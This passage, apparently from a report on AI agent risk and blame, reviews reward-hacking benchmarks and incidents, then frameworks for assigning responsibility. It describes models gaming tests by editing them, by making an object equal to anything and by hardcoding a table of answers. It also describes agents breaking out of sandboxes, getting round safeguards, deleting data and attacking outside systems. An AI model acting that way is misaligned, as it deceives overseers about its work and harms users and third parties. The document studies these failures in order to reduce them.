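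*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is sceptical for a more practical reason. Making an agent optimise less strongly restricts its planning even where strong planning is harmless, so the paper predicts a significant loss of performance and does not expect the method to be worth it. The paper also describes training in which the developer ignores results beyond a limited time horizon, so that the model has no incentive to set up an elaborate trick many steps ahead. Only the model developer can do that, so users and operators have to rely on cruder remedies, such as limiting how long the agent runs.

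### The arithmetic of another pass

Suppose that each pass through the loop carries a 0.1% chance of a harmful step and that the passes are independent. The chance that *n* passes are all harmless is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one harmful step is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This comes to about 1% after 10 passes, 5% after 50 and 63% after 1,000. An operator who will accept a 1% risk can therefore allow 10 passes.

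These figures are much lower if the agent can give up. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats finishing the task, stopping safely and doing something out of bounds as competing ways for a run to end on each pass. If the task is impossible, the agent can't finish it legitimately. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of doing harm and a 1% chance of giving up on each pass. The chance that it ever does harm is then 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 9%, however long the loop is allowed to run. If it can't give up, the risk reaches about 63% after 1,000 passes and keeps rising towards 100%.

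Bouke also treats the risk of harm as the chance that the agent attempts something out of bounds multiplied by the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. Halving either chance halves the risk, so revoking an old password can reduce it as much as retraining a model.

The simple calculation underestimates the risk if frustration makes the agent less careful. If the chance of a harmful step starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every failed pass, the total risk is about 5% after 10 passes and 73% after 50, compared with 1% and 5% in the simple calculation. A short test would give very little warning of this, because most of the risk comes in later passes. Telling the agent how many passes remain could also change its behaviour, so Bouke warns against applying a risk measured under one limit to another.

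Passes are also unlikely to be independent, because the same model faces the same obstacle with access to the same files each time. Suppose that 2% of runs have a stray password within reach, that the agent has a 5% chance of misusing it on each pass, and that the other runs are safe. The average risk per pass is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 passes only about 2% of runs have gone wrong, instead of the 63% expected if passes were independent, and each of those contains about 50 harmful steps. Removing the password would prevent all of this harm, whereas a step limit would do little to prevent the first misuse, since 92% of the dangerous runs would have gone wrong by the fiftieth pass.

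In an experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models played series of ten games of Wordle, a word puzzle, with the solution hidden where they could find it. They kept their memory between games. The models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they discovered the hack. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. A harness designer decides whether an agent keeps its memory between tasks. Clearing it might stop the repeated cheating, but the agent would also lose useful lessons.

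The risk of a large operation is particularly hard to calculate when its agents don't act independently. If 100 agents each have a 1% chance of doing harm and act independently, the chance that at least one does harm is 63%. If they share a model, a task or a message board, they may not act independently, and someone who knows only the 1% figure can't narrow that chance beyond somewhere between 1% and 100%.

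### ImpossibleBench

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created tasks like the ticket company's fortieth test. They started from two existing benchmarks: SWE-bench, in which agents repair bugs in real open-source projects, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version of a task, one expected answer is wrong. For example, a function that should return 2 has to return 3 to pass. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a contradictory copy, so the same input must produce two different answers.

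The researchers told the agents to follow the specification where it disagreed with the tests. Any agent that passed had therefore broken the rules, so the pass rate was also the cheating rate and no judge was needed. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any altered test that the official repair or an unchanged program could pass. The final set had 349 bug repairs and 103 puzzles, each in both versions.

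GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off bug repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting bug repairs, and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The findings on how changing the prompt and the harness affected cheating remain more relevant.

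| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Conflicting puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Conflicting puzzles | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Conflicting bug repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Conflicting bug repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
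| Multiple submissions instead of one | Conflicting bug repairs | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |
| Exit option added | Conflicting bug repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Exit option added | Conflicting bug repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest prompt told the agent to implement the specification, pass all the tests and not modify them. Leaving out the instruction to pass all the tests hardly reduced cheating, and GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the puzzles. One likely reason is that the harness still reported failed tests after every submission, so the agent could infer the goal. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification, and not to tailor the code to the tests. This reduced cheating on the puzzles, and none of the prompts significantly affected performance on the unaltered puzzles. A strict prompt reduced cheating much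 less on the bug repairs.

Models edited the tests even when explicitly told not to, and this was how the Claude models usually cheated. The OpenAI models used a wider range of tricks. GPT-5 made an object that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests could both pass. o3 wrote code that gave a different result the second time it compared the same two items. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified a cheat as "backward compatibility", and another AI model checking for cheating accepted the excuse.

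With up to ten submissions instead of one, agents completed slightly more of the ordinary bug repairs (83% instead of 80%), but they also cheated more often on the impossible ones (38% instead of 33%). Failure may make a model more inclined to cheat, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, but the effect is surprisingly small. If each submission had carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, ten submissions would have produced a rate of 98%. Whether a model cheated seems to have depended mostly on the model and the task, and much less on how many attempts it had already made.

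The exit option had a much larger effect. In the main experiment on bug repairs, the prompt already told agents to stop if they found a faulty test, but the harness kept returning failures and waiting for another turn. The researchers then added a phrase that an agent could submit to flag the task for a human, which ended the run at once. GPT-5's cheating fell by five-sixths, with a relatively small loss of performance on the ordinary tasks. Bouke points out that offering an exit may change a model's whole approach, so the figures don't show whether models that would have cheated left early or became less inclined to cheat. Either way, an instruction to stop seems to work better when the agent can end the run, and that depends on the harness designer rather than the prompt author.

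The same exit had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A later Anthropic research model took the exit in every replay where it had the option from the moment it lost its target, so the weak response is not a fixed trait of Claude models. A harness designer who offers a good exit therefore still depends on the model developer to train a model that will use it.

### Longer tasks and newer models

Unlike the tests in ImpossibleBench, which are wrong, ordinary tests are more often correct but incomplete, so an agent can pass them without doing the job. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging in size from a small data parser to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features as real users would, without adding requirements beyond the specification. The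 benchmark measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the quality of their programs. The gap between test results and quality grew with the size of the job. Among the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code, though size accounted for only a fifth of the variation. Deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together, which is closer to shoddy work than to cheating. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking, and a user who relies on the visible tests can't distinguish either from a working program.

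The harness played a part in one of the tricks. The task was to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex first wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of ready-made answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent discarded the genuine compiler because the table had a higher visible score. The model produced both programs, but whoever designed the search chose to rank them by the visible tests alone.

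Zhao and colleagues compared three such outer loops, one of them based on Huntley's Ralph technique. When Claude Code did the programming, the gap was between 43 and 48 points with all three. Running the loops longer did not reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it. Giving the agent more thorough visible tests narrowed the gap from 35 points to 9 for a database program but widened it by 25 points for the compiler.

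Agents also cheat on tasks that are possible. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 21% of runs with Kimi K2.5 and 76% with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's data. Five of the seven agents cheated more than half the time. A prompt that stressed valid results cut the rate by only about six percentage points, so the strict prompt's near-total success on ImpossibleBench's puzzles may not be typical.

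Two studies from 2026 measured giving up directly. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) identified the software tools that every successful agent had used on a task, then removed them. This produced 1,036 tasks. In a manually checked sample, about 95% were infeasible. The researchers told nine models to judge each task before starting and to answer "STOP" if they lacked the tools. The rate at which models wrongly continued ranged from 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (a small Qwen model). Wrongly continuing and then failing used two to five times as many tokens as stopping early.

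Splitting the work between a planner and a second model that carried out the plan reduced wrong continuation to 2.6% for the best pair. The choice of planner mattered most, perhaps because a planner has to list the tools it needs before the second model starts. This is encouraging for harness designers, but a planner that refused every task would have scored 0%. Larger Qwen models were better at stopping, but the largest Llama 3.1 model was worse than the next largest. Cheng and colleagues attribute this difference to how developers train each family.

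*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single flaw, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent scores only if it handles both correctly, so it can't do well by always refusing. Across 17 models, agents acted properly on 81% of the sound tasks and held back properly on 59% of the flawed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for the best paired score, at just under 60%. Gemini completed 90.5% of the sound tasks and held back on 65% of the flawed ones, while Opus completed 76.5% and held back on 79%.

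The agents were hardly more cautious when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. Several cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the flaw came to light partway through a task, 74% of the agents that failed to hold back carried on after receiving the evidence.

An unclear task is harder for an agent to handle overnight, when there may be nobody to answer its questions. *LHAW* (2026) describes a method for removing the goal, a constraint, an input or some context from long tasks to see whether agents notice. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that models given its 285 incomplete tasks differed widely in how they sought clarification. A prompt author who has tested how one model asks questions therefore can't assume that its replacement will behave the same way.

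Cheng et al. and Liu et al. gave agents credit for stopping when they should, but most evaluations do not. Of the 102 evaluations Bouke audited, only 26 fully counted a safe stop as a separate outcome, and 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from other failures. An agent that honestly gives up after two minutes can therefore get the same score as one that tries everything until its budget runs out. Developers who train or choose models by such scores have little reason to prefer the agent that stops early.

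METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, relied less on benchmarks. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It collected incidents from public documents, the companies and its own tests. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents faced with hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to. Overreaching included breaking out of sandboxes, getting round safeguards and using resources the agents were not meant to have. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent taking such extreme action to gain long-term power.

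A collection of incidents can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody counts the hard tasks that passed without trouble. METR also gave little weight to benchmarks of misbehaviour, which is a reason to be cautious about the percentages above. But its finding came from real use as well as tests, and is consistent with the results above on the circumstances in which agents go wrong. The finding was public two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had taken part in the assessment, so it had access to this general warning as well as its own more specific ones.

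### What the remedies cost

Any measure that stops a hopeless run can also stop one that would have succeeded. ImpossibleBench gives a rough idea of this tradeoff, because Zhong and colleagues tested models on both ordinary and impossible tasks.

| Remedy | Who controls it | Effect on cheating | Cost in solvable tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step or spending limit | The harness designer provides it; the operator or prompt author sets it | One submission instead of several: 38% to 33% | Correct repairs fell from 83% to 80% |
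| Independent success check | The prompt author supplies the tests; the harness designer decides whether the agent can read or edit them | Hiding the tests: almost to zero | Performance fell when tests were hidden, but recovered when agents could read and not edit them |
| Exit option | The harness designer builds it; the prompt author explains it; the model developer trains the model to use it | GPT-5: 54% to 9% | Relatively small |
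| Stated scope and rules | The prompt author writes them; the harness designer keeps them in view | GPT-5: 92% to 1% on puzzles, 66% to 54% on bug repairs | No significant loss on puzzles |

A limit on steps or spending is the easiest of these to set and the least selective. It ends hopeless runs and difficult but solvable ones at the same point, so it cuts off work on the hard problems people most want an agent to solve. But it works even when the model would not stop on its own.

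Success checks protect the user more than anyone else. Hidden tests would have exposed the fake compiler but not prevented the harm to the ticket company's partner. A stricter check can even increase the pressure to cheat by making the task harder to finish.

An option to quit improves an agent's safety more when the agent is told when to use it. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with risky or ambiguous instructions, using another AI model to grade safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling agents that they could quit improved safety by 0.17 points on average. Telling them when they must quit, for example if they could not rule out negative consequences, improved it by 0.40. Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 on average with this second instruction, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude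 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness, whereas GPT-4o's helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85. Since the researchers chose tasks in which quitting was often wise, the same instruction could reduce helpfulness more in everyday work.

Whether an exit is worthwhile depends on how many tasks are impossible. An operator might have 1,000 tasks, 50 of them impossible, and an exit that cuts cheating on the impossible ones from 54% to 9% but makes the agent abandon 3% of the solvable ones. (The 3% is an assumption.) The exit would prevent about 22 cheats and lose about 28 good results. That is well worth it if an abandoned task wastes ten minutes of somebody's time and a cheat could destroy a customer's data. If only five of the tasks were impossible, the exit would prevent about two cheats and lose 30 results, which is a harder decision. Because outsiders may suffer some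 of the harm from cheating, while the operator bears the loss from every abandoned task, an operator who considers only their own losses will make it too hard for agents to quit.

An accurate written scope has few drawbacks, though an agent may abandon a legitimate task that needs something the author forgot to permit. The scope can also be lost during a long run. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the harness periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. Bouke cites an experiment, *The Missing Boundary*, in which agents acted out of bounds in 87% of runs when the summary left out the rules on what they were authorised to do. In another part of the experiment, restoring the original boundary cut the rate from 62% to zero. So even when a prompt author states the scope perfectly, the agent can lose it because of a decision the harness designer made.

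Permissions and network barriers work even if the model loses track of its instructions or doesn't follow them. Bouke assigns responsibility for them mainly to whoever runs the environment, and found that in 20 of 22 published incidents the environment had let an out-of-scope action take effect. Removing a credential that a task doesn't need leaves every solvable task solvable, but somebody has to know the credential is there.

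## Dividing blame: causal measures, public judgement and the responsibility gap

When an agent has done harm, there are usually several changes that would have prevented it, and different people could have made them. In the ticket company's case, a milder prompt, a working exit or a more cautious model might each have saved the partner's orders. A list of causes gives all three equal weight, so it is little help in deciding who is most to blame or how to divide the cost.

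### Measuring a share of the cause

In 2004, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to grade causes. For each factor, count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on it, and call the smallest possible count *k*. The factor's degree of responsibility is then

1/(k + 1)

A but-for cause scores 1, because nothing else has to change for the outcome to depend on it, and a factor that is not a cause scores 0. The main example is an election. If a candidate wins by six votes to five, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

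Suppose the harm to the ticket company's partner required three conditions: an insistent prompt, the lack of a working exit and a model that would leave its scope. If any one had been missing, the partner would have kept its orders, so each scores 1. The scores are not shares, so they need not add up to any fixed total.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, does produce shares. To calculate them, we add the conditions one at a time, in every possible order, and attribute the harm in each order to the condition that completes the set needed to cause it. When all three conditions are necessary, that is always the last one added. Each comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets a one-third share.

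Now suppose that either the prompt or the missing exit, without the other, would have kept the agent running until it found the password. The model's willingness still scores 1. The prompt scores 1/2 because it would have been decisive if there had been a working exit, and the missing exit scores 1/2 because it would have been decisive without the prompt. Of the six possible orders, the model completes the set in four, the prompt in one and the missing exit in one.

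| What the harm required | Measure | Insistent prompt | No working exit | Willing model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | But-for cause? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All three | Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The model and either of the others | But-for cause? | No | No | Yes |
| The model and either of the others | Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
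| The model and either of the others | Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

When either the prompt or the lack of an exit would have been enough to keep the agent going, the but-for test clears both the prompt author and the harness designer. Each can truthfully object that the agent would have kept going anyway because of the other's mistake. Yet the partner would have lost nothing if both had done better, so each is using the other's mistake as an excuse. Courts have their own ways of handling several causes that would each have been enough to produce the harm.

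The answer also depends on how companies divide the work. If one company had both written the prompt and built the harness, its two choices together would be a but-for cause. Its Shapley share would be one half, compared with one sixth each for two separate firms. It would be odd if a company could reduce its responsibility by hiring a contractor to do half the work.

The prompt author's excuse also assumes, often wrongly, that the model would have been just as likely to leave its scope with a milder prompt. In ImpossibleBench, a strict prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on contradictory puzzles. If the insistent prompt is what made the model leave its scope, the prompt is a but-for cause whether or not there was an exit.

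Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, prefer the Shapley value because the older measure considers only the smallest set of changes. In one of their examples, either of two overlapping pairs of players could have prevented an outcome. All three players score 1/2 on the older measure, but the Shapley value gives 2/3 to the player in both pairs, whose help was needed either way. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, add that only the Shapley value meets three conditions they consider reasonable. Individual shares must add up to the blame of the whole group, renaming people must not change their shares, and a person who contributes more to the blame of every possible group must not get a smaller share.

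The requirement that shares add up is the most doubtful. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss the philosopher David Cooper, who compared some collective wrongs to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination and not from a measurable amount of each ingredient. Three conditions that are all necessary for a harm seem to combine in the same way. Giving each a one-third share is fair when there is no reason to distinguish them, but that share doesn't measure how much each contributed.

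Every score also depends on the causal model used. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that an act can be a cause in one reasonable model of events and not in another. He sees this as an advantage because people can then argue about which model better describes the world. When an agent is involved, people can settle some of these arguments by checking the record of its run. Suppose the exit was broken but the agent never tried it, because the prompt kept it working. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which two children throw stones at a bottle and one stone arrives first. In a sufficiently detailed model, only that throw is a cause. By the same reasoning, the untested exit contributed nothing to the run. In Anthropic's January incident, by contrast, the agent tried the command eight times, so the fault clearly mattered.

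Baier and colleagues object that if two assassins fire at the same moment, most people would hold both responsible, whichever bullet hits first. They have a point about blame, since a designer who ships an untested exit is equally careless whether or not an agent ever needs it. There is a stronger case for considering the order of events when deciding who should pay for a particular loss.

A real model's behaviour also usually varies between runs of the same scenario. Opus 4.7 accessed the real company's system in about 69% of Anthropic's replays, so removing a condition usually changes the probability of harm rather than determining whether it happens. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is an attempt to assign responsibility to individual players when outcomes are probabilistic.

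### What each party knew

Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as the degree of responsibility that a party could have expected before acting, given what it knew. Suppose one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets and nobody knows which. After the prisoner dies, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

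The parties to an agent's run usually know different things. Suppose again that harm requires a model that leaves its scope, together with either an insistent prompt or a missing exit. The prompt author has read only the product's advertising and puts the chance that the model will leave its scope at 2%. The harness designer has seen some bug reports and puts it at 10%. The model developer has run tests and puts it at 40%. The author thinks there is a 10% chance that the exit is missing, the designer expects half of all prompts to be insistent, and the developer agrees with both estimates. (All these numbers are invented.)

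| Party | Choice | Expected degree of responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt author | Writes an insistent prompt | 0.02 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ½) = 0.019 |
| Harness designer | Provides no working exit | 0.10 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½) = 0.075 |
| Model developer | Releases the model | 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 |

The halves appear because the prompt and the missing exit each score only 1/2 when both are present. The 0.55 is the chance that at least one of them is present. The developer gets more than eleven times as much blame as the prompt author, although the developer's degree of responsibility after the event is only twice as high.

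On this definition, a party can reduce its blame by avoiding information. Chockler and Halpern therefore allow a court to consider what the party should have known. They give the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero based on what they believed, but high if they should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. Likewise, if the prompt author should have read a warning that put the risk at 20%, their blame rises tenfold, to 0.19.

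Much of the disagreement about the Hugging Face break-in is of this kind. Restarting the evaluation on 7 July was plainly a cause, but it is harder to say what the people who approved it knew or should have known. The question is harder still for a company, because each of OpenAI's teams knew different facts. Friedenberg and Halpern admit that it is unclear what a group's knowledge should mean. They mention the option of using the beliefs that society would expect of a reasonable party, which would stop a company from benefiting when its teams fail to talk to each other.

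The 2004 definition deliberately leaves out intentions and alternatives. Friedenberg and Halpern start from a later formula, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, that takes account of what it would have cost to act differently:

blameworthiness = increase in the chance of harm × (N − extra cost of the alternative)/N

*N* determines how much cost matters, and the formula uses whichever alternative gives the highest result. In the earlier example of a 1,000-pass run, the risk of harm was about 63% if the agent couldn't give up and about 9% if it could. Let *N* be 100, and suppose that a tested exit costs 1, while having a person watch every pass costs 80 and removes the risk entirely. Omitting the exit scores 0.54 × 0.99, or about 0.53. Omitting the supervision scores 0.63 × 0.20, or about 0.13. This fits the common-sense view that failing to test an abort command is harder to excuse than failing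 to supervise an agent constantly.

### Who answers for the model's share

When either the prompt or the missing exit was enough to lead a willing model to do harm, the model's willingness has the largest Shapley share, at two thirds. Baier and colleagues hold that only someone who could have chosen otherwise can carry responsibility, so an event that merely follows from other people's choices can't. If the model could not have chosen otherwise, its share must pass to whoever made it willing, most obviously the developer.

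The share of blame passes to the developer in full only if the developer could have produced a model that would have stopped. Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5 that was trained on some impossible tasks, but released a different one. It thought the two would have behaved similarly, so its choice of version may not account for the whole share. If no known training would have removed the tendency to keep going, the developer's relevant choice was to release the model at all, or to release it without a warning.

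Many developers also build harnesses. If the same company trained the willing model and gave it no way to stop, it supplied everything the harm required, and the insistent prompt added nothing. The company's Shapley share is then 1 and the prompt author's is 0. However, this result applies to few users of commercial products, because Codex and Claude Code provide ways to stop. A user who switches these off supplies that condition and takes on its share.

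### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with some machines, the share of blame cannot justly pass to anyone. He held that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the consequences, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is.

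A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. The error is not necessarily a defect either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

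One of the best replies to Matthias is in his own footnote, which concedes a lot by allowing that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. A dog's owner can know that it bites without being able to predict which visitor it will bite. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could likewise expect another escape attempt without being able to predict the details.

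The responsibility gap is also narrower for negligence than for intentional wrongdoing. Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*, distinguish two versions of the control and knowledge conditions. Culpability for an intentional act requires a free choice and actual knowledge of the facts, while negligence requires only that the party caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it. The ticket company's developer did not know that the agent would log in to the partner's server, so she is not culpable for an intentional act, but she may well have been negligent.

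Today's agents also differ from the lift because developers normally finish training a model before customers use it, so they can test the same model they sell. An agent that rewrites its own instructions, as the matplotlib agent may have done, is closer to Matthias's example, although its operator could still have read the file containing those instructions.

In Baier and colleagues' theory, a harm can have nobody responsible for it only if all the parties acting together could not have guaranteed avoiding it, or if the harm was never possible. None of the incidents meets either condition, because people could have stopped every agent. This is a weaker argument against a responsibility gap than it appears, because people can always avoid harm from a machine by never switching it on, and it would be unreasonable to demand that of everyone.

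Some harm would still occur even if everybody took reasonable care. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 attacked 3 times out of 25 despite an order not to. If a well-tested model did the same thing once in a million runs, there might be nobody to blame. Matthias points out that society already deals with faultless accidents by spreading the cost through taxes and insurance. Victims could therefore be compensated even when nobody is to blame.

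### Many hands and crumple zones

When many people each have a little control over an outcome, the group can be clearly responsible even though it is hard to say how much responsibility any member has. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in 1980. Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate it with a hundred fishermen who share a lake. If ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, concludes that his own restraint would achieve nothing, and overfishes too. Because each is right about the others, each has almost no individual blame.

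One of the agents in the Hugging Face attack similarly wrote that its peers were already taking part. About 700 agents joined in. If any ten could have carried out the attack, one agent's participation would have been decisive only if 690 others had dropped out, so its degree of responsibility would be 1/691.

Friedenberg and Halpern's solution is to assess the group before its members, based on how hard it would have been for them to coordinate. A group of fishermen deserves little blame if they have no common language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on a limit. Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members. By this standard, OpenAI's teams deserve a lot of blame, because they worked for the same company and could have told one another what they had seen. A company can also prevent the problem by giving one person the authority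 and the duty to stop a run, as OpenAI has since tried to do.

When responsibility is hard to trace, the nearest person often gets too much of it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of a human who had limited control over it.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. News reports blamed the operators, who had shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full while the reactor lost water. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters, and a clogged filter set off the accident. Elish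 sees the same danger for the safety driver of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

With AI agents, the person at risk is often a user who wrote one sentence or an employee who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day. PocketOS was in a position somewhat like that of the control room operators, because nothing had warned it that a token made for managing web domains could delete its production data. But Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, and she does not argue that the nearest person is always innocent. The matplotlib agent's operator was also the nearest person, and could have prevented the attack by reading a blog post. The nearest person's share of the blame should depend on how much they could see and how easily they could have intervened.

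### Does a model meet the conditions?

A model clearly makes a causal difference, since some models did severe harm far more often than others in Anthropic's simulated exercises.

The evidence on knowledge is more mixed. OpenAI's agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their authorisation, which shows explicit knowledge. When asked, Opus 4.7 could say that it had no permission to attack a real company, but it almost never raised this itself. Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence as real when it saw each piece separately, but almost none of it during the run. This might count as wilful blindness in a person, which is a weak excuse, but a model could also have failed to connect the information. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

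Control is harder to establish. The same model sometimes attacked and sometimes refused, but that variation could be chance. A better sign of control is whether the model changes course when it has a good reason to. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 kept attacking despite extensive evidence that its target was a real outsider, but an order not to attack usually stopped it. It responded to instructions much more than to the prospect of harm. That is enough control to make the prompt author's words important, but it is not the moral judgement people expect from someone they blame.

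Matthias describes two things people may mean by holding someone responsible. The first is that the person should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs. Models readily produce such explanations, but these are poor evidence of what they intended or believed. Mythos 5 withdrew more than half of its admissions of risk when researchers asked why it was continuing. The second is that it is appropriate to resent the person or be grateful to them. This seems to require someone who can understand and care about the wrong, and it is uncertain whether a model can.

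Current models therefore meet the conditions only in a weak sense. Because developers can correct a model by retraining it, they have good reason to investigate its reasoning, but they can do both without deciding whether it deserves blame. Even if the model did deserve blame, the humans would not deserve less, just as a manager who sends out an employee known to be reckless is still at fault when the employee is too.

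### How the public divides blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how ordinary people divide responsibility. They recruited about 690 people in Britain and the United States for five online studies. Each participant read a short story about a hack that cost a bank and its customers millions of dollars, then rated everyone involved from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and how well they could have foreseen the outcome. The ratings did not have to add up to 100. An AI did the hacking in all but one study, and the researchers varied who had decided what.

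| Story | User's causal rating | AI's causal rating | Developer's causal rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User told the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | Not in the story |
| User asked for money quickly; AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 | Not in the story |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | Not in the story |
| User ordered the hack; developer had known of the danger | 86 | 54 | 78 |
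| User asked for money; developer had not tested enough | 38 | 73 | 82 |

The large change came when the AI chose the means, and letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. In nearly all the incidents above, a human set a harmless goal and the agent chose a harmful way to reach it, so a jury might well begin by holding the AI more responsible than the user.

The user who asked for money quickly and the AI that hacked the bank would both score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, because the theft needed both. But participants saw a large difference between them. Their written explanations often mentioned intention, foreseeability, autonomy and broken rules, most of which the formal measure leaves out.

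They also judged humans more harshly than AIs for the same act. In a version with the roles reversed, an AI asked a man to make money quickly and he chose to hack the bank. They gave him a causal rating of 93, compared with 80 for an AI that did the same.

Participants blamed the developer heavily even though it was far from the theft. In the story with insufficient testing, they rated its blame at 82, significantly higher than the AI's 68 and more than twice the user's 36. They judged a developer that had skipped adequate tests about as harshly as one that had found the danger and released the system anyway. Both stories described a developer at fault, so the study does not show how people would judge a careful one.

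Adding the developer lowered the user's causal rating from 51 to 38, even though the new story also mentioned that the user had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. The AI's ratings barely changed. Carro and Lagnado argue that this counts against the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI acts autonomously. The result does show that the public is willing to blame someone, but a survey can't settle Matthias's claim that such blame would be unjust.

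In the last study, the researchers divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the tool a causal rating of 78 and the language model 69. The difference was not significant when the user had ordered the hack. The tool roughly corresponds to the part of a harness that executes the model's requests. But the story described it as acting "autonomously", so participants may have credited it with decisions that the model would make in a real system.

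Describing the AI as two parts also cut the user's causal rating from 51 to 25, although his actions were the same. A lawyer defending a user would therefore have good reason to describe the system in as much detail as possible, and a developer's lawyer to keep the description simple.

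## United States v. Morris and criminal liability for a program that runs on

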